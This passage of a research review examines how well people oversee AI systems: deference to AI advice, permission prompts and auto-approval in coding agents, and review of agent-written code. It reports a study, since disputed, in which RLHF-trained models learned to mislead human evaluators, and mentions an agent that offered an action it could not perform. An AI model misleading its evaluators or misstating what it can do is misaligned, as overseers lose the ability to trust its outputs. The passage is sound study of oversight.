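With the money and feedback, people challenged the AI more when it was wrong and less when it was right. Their sensitivity to the difference rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they had not just become more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The same treatment also raised scores on a puzzle done without AI from 42% to 64%, which suggests that people were thinking harder about the puzzles themselves. They still accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

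Time pressure, often blamed for over-reliance on AI, did not increase it in an experiment with 485 people. Participants who had 30 seconds for each puzzle followed 72% of the AI's wrong answers, and those with no limit followed 75%. Participants with the time limit solved fewer puzzles, with or without the AI.

A reviewer who cannot tell whether an answer is right can at least decline to endorse it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always answer "I don't know". The researchers chose details that people were unlikely to have described online, and used a model that got almost all of them wrong.

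In one experiment with 843 people, some participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% |
| AI, no stakes | 2% | 11% |
| No AI, stakes | 41% | 27% |
| AI, stakes | 8% | 16% |

Stakes made people with access to the AI consult it less often and get more answers right, but they were still much less willing to admit ignorance than people without access. The pattern was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. In another experiment, people with access to the AI were about twice as confident as those without it, though they were right much less often.

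Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly. But all of them got the hardest question wrong, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone who had just received several correct answers from such a system would have little reason to doubt its wrong one. The experiments did not test this, because participants used a model that was almost always wrong.

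Small payments made a difference in both of these studies, but in the speed-dating experiment a bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction did not change how often people followed the model. One possible reason is that effort helped more in the puzzles, which people could solve by thinking, while nobody can work out for certain whom a stranger wants to see again. On the film questions, people could also lose money by answering wrongly and avoid the loss by not answering. If so, higher stakes will improve oversight only where reviewers have a way to find the error or a safe alternative to approving the output.

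### Errors that look right

People may also miss more errors because a system's errors have become more convincing. Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When the people giving feedback can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, the training rewards both equally. RLHF could therefore lower the detection rate without lowering the error rate, so people would miss more errors while the model seemed to be improving.

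Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this had happened. Their evaluators had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. Wen and colleagues found that training made people approve of the output more often but did not necessarily make it more correct. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

| What people judged | Mistaken judgments before training | After training |
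|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, trained on a reward made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Answers to questions, trained on a general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Computer programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Models rewarded in training for being correct, rather than for an imperfect substitute, misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded, and that a developer could make a model more capable without making its errors more persuasive.

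Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and very easy for the model to exploit. By their account, the reward in the programming task depended on whether the model's program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, not on human approval. When they corrected one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. A reader's comment under *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, reports that Wen defends the original setup as realistic.

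The critics accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they object to this demonstration. Without it, the size of the effect under normal training is unknown. The quiz tournament gives some evidence that people judge answers by the wrong signs, whatever the cause. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question predicted whether an agent was right, but players were swayed by quotations and by a superficial resemblance between the explanation and the question. An agent could therefore become more persuasive by quoting more, without becoming more accurate. When the players and an agent disagreed, choosing by the agent's stated confidence was little better than guessing.

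Good explanations can also help. Players were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an agent's explanation cited specific clues from the question. They could check those clues against the question, which they couldn't do with a confidence score.

### Separating quality from reputation

The experiments differ in what they varied:

| Study | Real quality | Reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
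| Dell'Acqua | Varied: 75%, 85% or nearly 100% right | Varied along with quality | Agreement rose from 53% to 85% |
| Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, first experiment | Same for all | Varied: no claim, or 60% to 95% | High claims increased following, but less after feedback |
| Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, third experiment | Varied in the first half, same in the second | Varied separately: 50% or 90% | A better record and a higher claim both increased following |
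| Rechkemmer and Yin | Varied | Varied | Both generally mattered more than the model's confidence |
| Anthis and colleagues | Varied: 10%, 30% or 50% errors | No claims made | Bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as errors rose |
| Gor and colleagues | Varied, but teams chose their agents | Hidden by nicknames | Teams muted accurate agents less |
| Shaw and Nave | About half wrong for everyone | Not varied | People followed 80% of the wrong answers they consulted |
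| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost always wrong | Not varied | "I don't know" answers nearly disappeared |
| Wen and colleagues | Compared before and after training | Not varied | Evaluators made more mistakes, but the result is disputed |

Whenever researchers varied an AI system's actual quality, people relied more on the better system. This is sensible, and in Anthis's experiment people seem to have adjusted their reliance too little. The studies of language models that were wrong at least half the time show that people can defer heavily to an unreliable system, so deference does not require high capability. These studies cannot show whether deference grows as a system improves, because all participants had an equally poor adviser.

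A claimed accuracy of 90% is also a narrow kind of reputation. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied differently on an algorithm depending on whether it was described as a novice or an expert, but none of the experiments in the table gave people the same answers labeled once as an older model's and once as a newer model's. Such a test would be cheap to run because it needs no new AI, only one set of right and wrong answers with two different labels. It would show whether people catch fewer errors when they believe they are using the newer model.

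These experiments also cover a limited range of AI quality. Dell'Acqua's near-perfect AI made almost no errors for people to catch, and the speed-dating models that were right every time made none. Dell'Acqua's next-best AI was wrong 15% of the time. Many AI systems now used at work are much more accurate than that on routine tasks, but in an hour-long experiment they would make too few errors for researchers to measure how often people catch them.

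## Approving what coding agents do

An hour-long experiment yields only a few dozen judgments from each person, but a programmer who works with a coding agent may approve dozens or hundreds of its actions in a day, and the software can log them all. A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. The user describes a task, and the agent works through it, using the result of each action to choose the next. Before some actions, the program that runs the agent stops and shows a *permission prompt*, a request for approval of that one action.

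When a coding agent asks permission to act, the user can approve the action once, approve it and tell the program not to ask again about similar commands, or reject it. She can also interrupt the agent while it is working, or turn off the prompts so that it acts without asking. Many agents can write a plan for her to approve before they change anything. Agents differ in which actions require approval by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents and found that three asked before changing files in the user's own project and three did not.

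### Auto-approval and interruption

The most detailed logs are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and cover Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the program approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops.)

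Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The logs fit that conclusion, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that people are more vigilant. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by rejecting one, but users who have turned off approval prompts can only interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace rejections. Anthropic did not report how rejections changed with experience. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

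The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The logs cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users reached that point late in the period, when newer models were available, so experience and model capability rose together.

Turn lengths in the logs help a little in separating the two. The longest 0.1% of turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. If people gave the agent more freedom purely because it had become more capable, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were also gaining trust and setting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. But capability may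 still have mattered, since people can take weeks to discover what a new model can do. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and they brought different work.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff seem to have stepped in less because less went wrong, but confirming this would require the success rates themselves, and Anthropic gave only the doubling. If success rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, and staff intervened less often per failure. If it rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two-thirds, and staff intervened more often per failure. The success figure also covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which of them had succeeded.

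People may also supervise larger tasks less because, as Anthropic points out, approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Claude estimated both percentages, and it tended to count human involvement where there was none.

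### One dangerous command

These logs do not show how many harmful actions users caught. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that tested this directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

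Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model decides whether each action can go ahead. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands. Adding a tester would have raised that only to 89.6%, because testers rejected just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant prompts do not make people behave safely, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of these commands through.

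Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. A better model cannot explain a decline within a single session. The later commands also don't seem to have been harder to recognise, since auto mode blocked the same share however long the session had lasted. The obvious remaining difference is the number of prompts the tester had already answered.

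Repetition could have had this effect because testers got used to approving requests, or because they inferred from a long run of harmless ones that the agent was safe. That inference would be weak, because after 50 harmless requests in a row a tester could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% are dangerous. Tiredness may also have contributed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not describe how it chose when to show the command. If it did so after a set amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been those who clicked fastest.

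Repetition explains only a small part of the testers' failure. Even early in a session, they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with 86% overall. Because they caught so few to begin with, becoming less attentive made little difference to safety. When the detection rate falls from 17% to 5%, the share of dangerous commands that get through rises from 83% to 95%. An agent that proposed such commands 13% less often would offset that increase.

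The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have checked less than a programmer would at work. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them check more. Anthropic did not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so we cannot tell whether they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment in an announcement that auto mode would replace permission prompts by default for most subscribers. In the same announcement, it claimed that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

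The announcement includes some evidence from real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

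### Approving by habit

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click without reading, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% of them if only 3% deserved to be refused.

Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate in the earlier post, so rejections may have fallen from 7% to 3% within a short time. Better agents or less careful users could have caused this, and the company did not explain how it counted either figure. Users had also been writing rules that approve routine commands automatically, which should have left riskier prompts for people to answer and, if anything, raised the rejection rate.

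Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Other researchers have found similar habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the 18 interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said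 they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and 3 said they read prompts carefully.

Approving requests with little scrutiny is not always complacency. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. Someone who approves everything in a sandbox and reads everything elsewhere may be dividing her attention well, even if her high approval rate makes her seem careless.

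### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but there are several other possible reasons, some unrelated to attention.

A user may reject a plan because she dislikes one of its many decisions. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and users objected to each one 3% of the time, they would reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, of plans. They would then be no more critical of each decision in a plan than of each command.

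People may also have stronger views about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A user who asks for a login page knows what she wants it to look like but may not care which command installs the software behind it. She may also reject a plan just to add a requirement she forgot, which is easy because the agent has not yet changed anything. Some of the 39% are therefore probably revisions rather than caught errors.

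Plans also contain more of the information a reviewer needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs, found that plans and side-by-side views of file changes were the most informative things users approve. Most prompts in commercial products show a one-line raw command, which was among the least informative.

Finally, plans are rare, so users have less chance to get used to approving them. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to make public, requests to approve a plan made up about 0.15% of the agents' nearly two million actions but were the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. This independently supports the contrast that Anthropic found, though a plan is also a natural place to stop because the agent is already waiting. Rarity cannot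 be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts.

An experimenter could find out which reasons matter by showing some people a harmful step in a plan and showing others the same step in a permission prompt.

### Prompts that hide the consequences

A user who reads every prompt may still approve a harmful action, because the prompt shows the command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the file contains. They collected 290 public reports in which agents damaged or leaked files, or could have done so, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was not informative enough (some reports had both problems). These numbers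 don't show how often review fails, because people rarely report the times when it works.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice data into the file it is requesting permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

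One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. A second group also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier actions. A third saw the same facts as the second, arranged around a statement of what the action would lead to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar test with people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

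| Study and type of prompt | Unwanted requests | Rejected when unwanted | Rejected when harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, command | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

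More information helped Hossain's volunteers tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the stated consequence. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from rearranging those facts could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people.

Uninformative prompts explain Anthropic's result less convincingly, because its commands were meant to be clearly dangerous as written. The rarity of danger may matter more, since Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command per session. But the studies differ in their participants, tasks and definitions of harm. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as unwanted, though some participants may have been happy for the assistant to add $12 travel insurance.

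In another of Yan's groups, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and people answered only the other ten prompts, which included all seven unwanted actions. They rejected 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. The simulated day took only about two minutes of decisions, which is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so fewer prompts might still help over a working week.

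### Independent records of agent use

The best independent evidence on whether users challenge agents less over time comes from Baumann and colleagues, whose collection includes almost 18,000 sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or told it something was broken after about 46% of turns. These rates stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, while coding agents improved rapidly and users handed over more of the work. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

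This counts against a general decline in challenges, at least among these users. However, they were early adopters, and 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. The collection also excludes sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. The rate could have stayed stable because people set harder tasks as the agent made fewer mistakes on easy ones. A language model classified the messages, and it matched human judgments about whether a message was an objection in only 79% of test cases.

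The collection also casts doubt on one of Anthropic's more reassuring findings, that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask, which it did in only about 3% of turns.

Users can object often and still miss important errors. Many of their messages reported that the program did not work, which a user can discover by running it without reading any code, but a security flaw may cause no visible problem. Users who left practically all the coding to the agent objected about as often as other users, but an automated scanner found 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in their code as in code that people wrote themselves.

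## Reviewing code written by AI

Code an agent has written usually has to pass another check before it becomes part of a shared project. The agent, or the person using it, submits the code as a pull request, and somebody reviews it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. One or more reviewers read the changes and comment on particular lines, the author responds and revises, and the reviewers eventually accept or reject the result. If they accept it, someone merges it into the project. Reviewers look for defects, but review also teaches people about each other's code and gives a team shared responsibility for it.

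GitHub, the website that hosts the public projects discussed below, records the time of each review, any comments, and the reviewer's verdict (approve, request changes, or comment without deciding). The project's history also shows whether someone later reverted, or undid, the change. These records cover months of real work, which the experiments on AI advice could not. However, they don't show how carefully anyone read the code, and nobody has labelled the changes that contained errors. Someone who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as someone who approves it unread. Researchers can therefore count challenges, but they have to guess what share of errors reviewers catch.

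### Approving more and commenting less

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues studied pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to public projects between January and July 2025. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in all, and compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

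| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without giving a verdict. The table compares the two extremes. Approval rose less between the first and second halves of people's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of people, fell for 28%, and did not change for 20%.

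One possible explanation is that reviewers were becoming more lenient about all code. To test this, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent-written code and 37.8% of human-written code. By June, the approval rate for agent-written code was about ten points higher than for human-written code, partly because the human-written rate had dropped to 29.1%, so general leniency cannot explain the reversal. But the comparison does not control for the difficulty of the work. If teams were handing routine changes to agents, the changes people still wrote would have been harder to get right, and approval of agent-written code would have risen relative to human-written code even if reviewers were as careful as ever. The median agent-written pull request did not get smaller over the period, but size is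 only a rough guide to difficulty.

Approval may also have risen because the agents improved. Better agents should affect everyone's reviews from the same date, whereas habituation should depend on how many reviews a person has done. Yu and colleagues fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers that predicted approval from experience and calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with date for only 46%, which suggests that experience mattered more. The two are hard to separate, though, because everyone gains experience as the months pass, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews. Experience can also lead to better code, because reviewers who assign the agent's work learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them. They may then see fewer mistakes even if the agent stays the same.

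People who reviewed several agents became 9 to 10 points more approving of each of Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, since an improvement in one agent would not make people more approving of the others. But the developers of all these agents released updates during 2025, so the agents may all have improved.

Yu and colleagues suspect habituation mainly because reviewers wrote fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. But in the models of rational checking, well-founded trust reduces inspection too. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because they mostly record what a reviewer found. If an agent makes fewer mistakes, an equally careful reviewer will have less to write about. People whose approval rate rose most also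 tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), but fewer mistakes could explain this too, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will approve the code and say little about it. Requests for changes halved, which could mean that agents made half as many serious mistakes or that reviewers caught half as many. Without a measure of code quality, we can't tell which from the records.

The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. This probably reflects a backlog rather than longer reading, since reviewers were commenting less. But waiting time and approval were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so the backlog does not clearly account for the rise in approvals.

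If reviewers were putting in less effort, their comments might have become vaguer. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) checked 10,104 comments by the same 400 reviewers, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments named specific pieces of code, and whether they asked a question or called for action. Reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, but none of these measures declined, and the average comment stayed between 16 and 20 words long. This is evidence against a general decline in effort, although reviewers could have read some changes properly and approved others unread.

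Yu, Liu and Zhang did find a subtler change. They converted each comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for comments of similar meaning. Individual reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would produce, but each person's comments changed in a different way. That may only mean that their projects had moved on to other work. A program trained on these differences could tell whether five consecutive comments came from the first or second half of a reviewer's comments 66% of the time. Always guessing "second" would have been right 55% of the time. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how often comments named specific code, so a manager who watched reviewers' wording would probably notice a change in approval only after it had happened.

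### Whether anyone reviews at all

Records of reviews leave out the changes that nobody reviewed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted these too in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). They collected the pull request histories of 2,860 public projects that had accepted work from both AI agents and people, as background to a theory of code review that they built from practitioners' writing.

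In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written changes. A minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed changes; in the median project, almost every merged change had some human review in every month. In May 2025, 34% of the projects that used agents merged all of the agents' work without review, and by February 2026 only 13% did. Projects that skipped reviews seem to have considered the risk, since they left 69% of agent-written changes to tests unreviewed but only 25% of bug fixes. The median time to merge an agent-written change also rose, from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours.

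Agarwal and colleagues found that oversight grew, and they point out that Yu and colleagues found the opposite. Both findings can be true because Yu and colleagues studied what active reviewers decide, while Agarwal and colleagues studied whether anyone reviews a change at all. For example, a project could start reviewing every change while each review became less thorough.

Such a project might still catch more errors than before. If errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes, and the share reviewed rises from 50% to 88%, reviewers' detection rate can fall by up to 43% before the project catches fewer errors overall. Wider coverage could even increase approvals, because a team that starts reviewing routine changes it used to merge unread will see more changes that deserve approval.

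The timing also differs, because the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied end in July 2025, when the fall in unreviewed changes had just begun. Reviewers may have become less critical in the first half of 2025 and more careful afterwards, but neither study can confirm this.

### Who counts as a reviewer

The Carnegie Mellon result also depends on how one treats the person who asked the agent for the change. If she comments on the pull request and nobody else does, the study counts the change as having had human review. Averaged across projects and over the whole period, the people who took part in reviews were as follows:

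| Who took part | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The top row is higher than the monthly figures for early 2026 because it includes the early months and gives small projects as much weight as large ones.)

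Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on who counts as its author. Of human-written changes, 48.0% had independent review. For agent-written changes, the figure was 65.5% if the agent counts as the author and the person who invoked it as an independent reviewer, but 25.4% if that person counts as the author and the agent as her tool.

Whether to count reviews by the person who requested the code depends on the question. She is overseeing an AI system, so her review counts if the question is whether people still check AI. But she chose the task and wrote the instructions, and she may not notice if they were wrong, whereas a colleague might. Among agent-written changes that had some human review, the share that involved a second person grew only modestly over the period, so much of the improvement since mid-2025 may consist of people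 checking what their own agents produced.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used the same collection of pull requests as Yu and colleagues. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI reviewers, and 16% had comments from a person. In the projects where agent-written and human-written pull requests could be compared, people took part in reviewing both at nearly the same rate (30.1% and 30.8%). Duma and colleagues counted approval without a comment as no review, which makes human involvement look rarer than it was.

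The larger difference was in how people took part. About a quarter of their comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI, such as telling Copilot to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. An instruction like this is a challenge because it corrects the agent's work, even though it doesn't look like a traditional review. But the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as direct human review include "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). Neither category is a good measure of how closely people examined the code.

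Longer discussions do not necessarily mean closer scrutiny either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a person started had 11.8% more comments when an agent had written the code than when a human had. In one of them, a reviewer went back and forth with an agent that had offered to open a separate pull request and then admitted that it couldn't. Questions about what the code was for or why it was written that way made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agent-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Reviewers may have cared less about the reasons behind agent-written code, or they may have doubted that an agent could explain them.

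In the same conversations, developers challenged or ignored AI reviewers most of the time. They adopted 16.6% of the specific edits that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. More than 85% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. This doesn't look like deference, but it is weak evidence of vigilance, because developers may ignore a suggestion without considering it.

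### More code than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month, when AI wrote about 90% of new pull requests.

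| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Had any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Had a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Had human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Had an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved twice as many as before. It looks as if people had a fixed amount of time for careful reviews and approved the rest without comment.

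The number of pull requests tripled, so the number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds even though their share nearly halved. Over the same period, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written code less strictly than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after first review. The company also caused some of the fall in human review when it began letting AI approve certain changes late in the period.

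If weaker review had let many more faults through, we would expect developers to have undone a larger share of changes. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests per developer, measured the same way, rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts did not become a larger share of the work. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than to follow it with a new feature. Lijo's model predicts roughly this pattern for well-informed reviewers.

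Reverts are a crude measure of missed errors, however, because somebody has to notice the fault and then decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than pull requests in general, by a factor of 2.6, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not conclude that it held up, since a security flaw or a design that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

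*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) offers little support for the possibility that AI reviewers caught errors that people no longer looked for. The study examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects before and after AI reviewers arrived. In many of these projects, reviews that AI agents started reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone, but their quality was no better. The study measured quality by the absence of warning signs such as very large changes or missing descriptions, so it does not show how many bugs the AI reviewers found.

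### Reviewing code with planted faults

An experiment can supply what these records lack, because the researchers can plant the faults themselves. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four short Python files to review, each with several planted faults, and tracked their eye movements. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools became common, but some passages were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code cannot explain the results.

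Participants spent longer looking at code when it had the label, about 15 seconds (60%) longer for one 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of the same length with or without the label, which suggests that they did not read it in finer detail. The label also showed the instructions that the tool had supposedly received, and 14 participants said they used these in their review. Some kept looking back and forth between the instructions and the code. At least part of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the two rather than from suspicion of AI.

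Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults participants found, and told them their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore shows that believing an AI wrote the code can attract attention, but not whether that attention helped them find faults. It may have, since earlier eye-tracking research cited in the paper found that people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. Participants also first encountered the tool during a one-hour session. Testing for habituation would require giving developers weeks of mostly good code from the same tool and then counting how many planted faults they caught.

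### Complacency, justified trust or overload

Overload is the best-supported explanation, at least in the company that He and colleagues studied. Reviewers there kept writing comments at the same pace even though there were more pull requests, and most of the extra ones were approved without comment or got no human review. This can happen without reviewers trusting AI more, but it is still partly an effect of AI's growing abilities, because tools that write more usable code give people more to review. It is unclear how much of the extra output came from better models, since developers were also using the tools more as new models were released.

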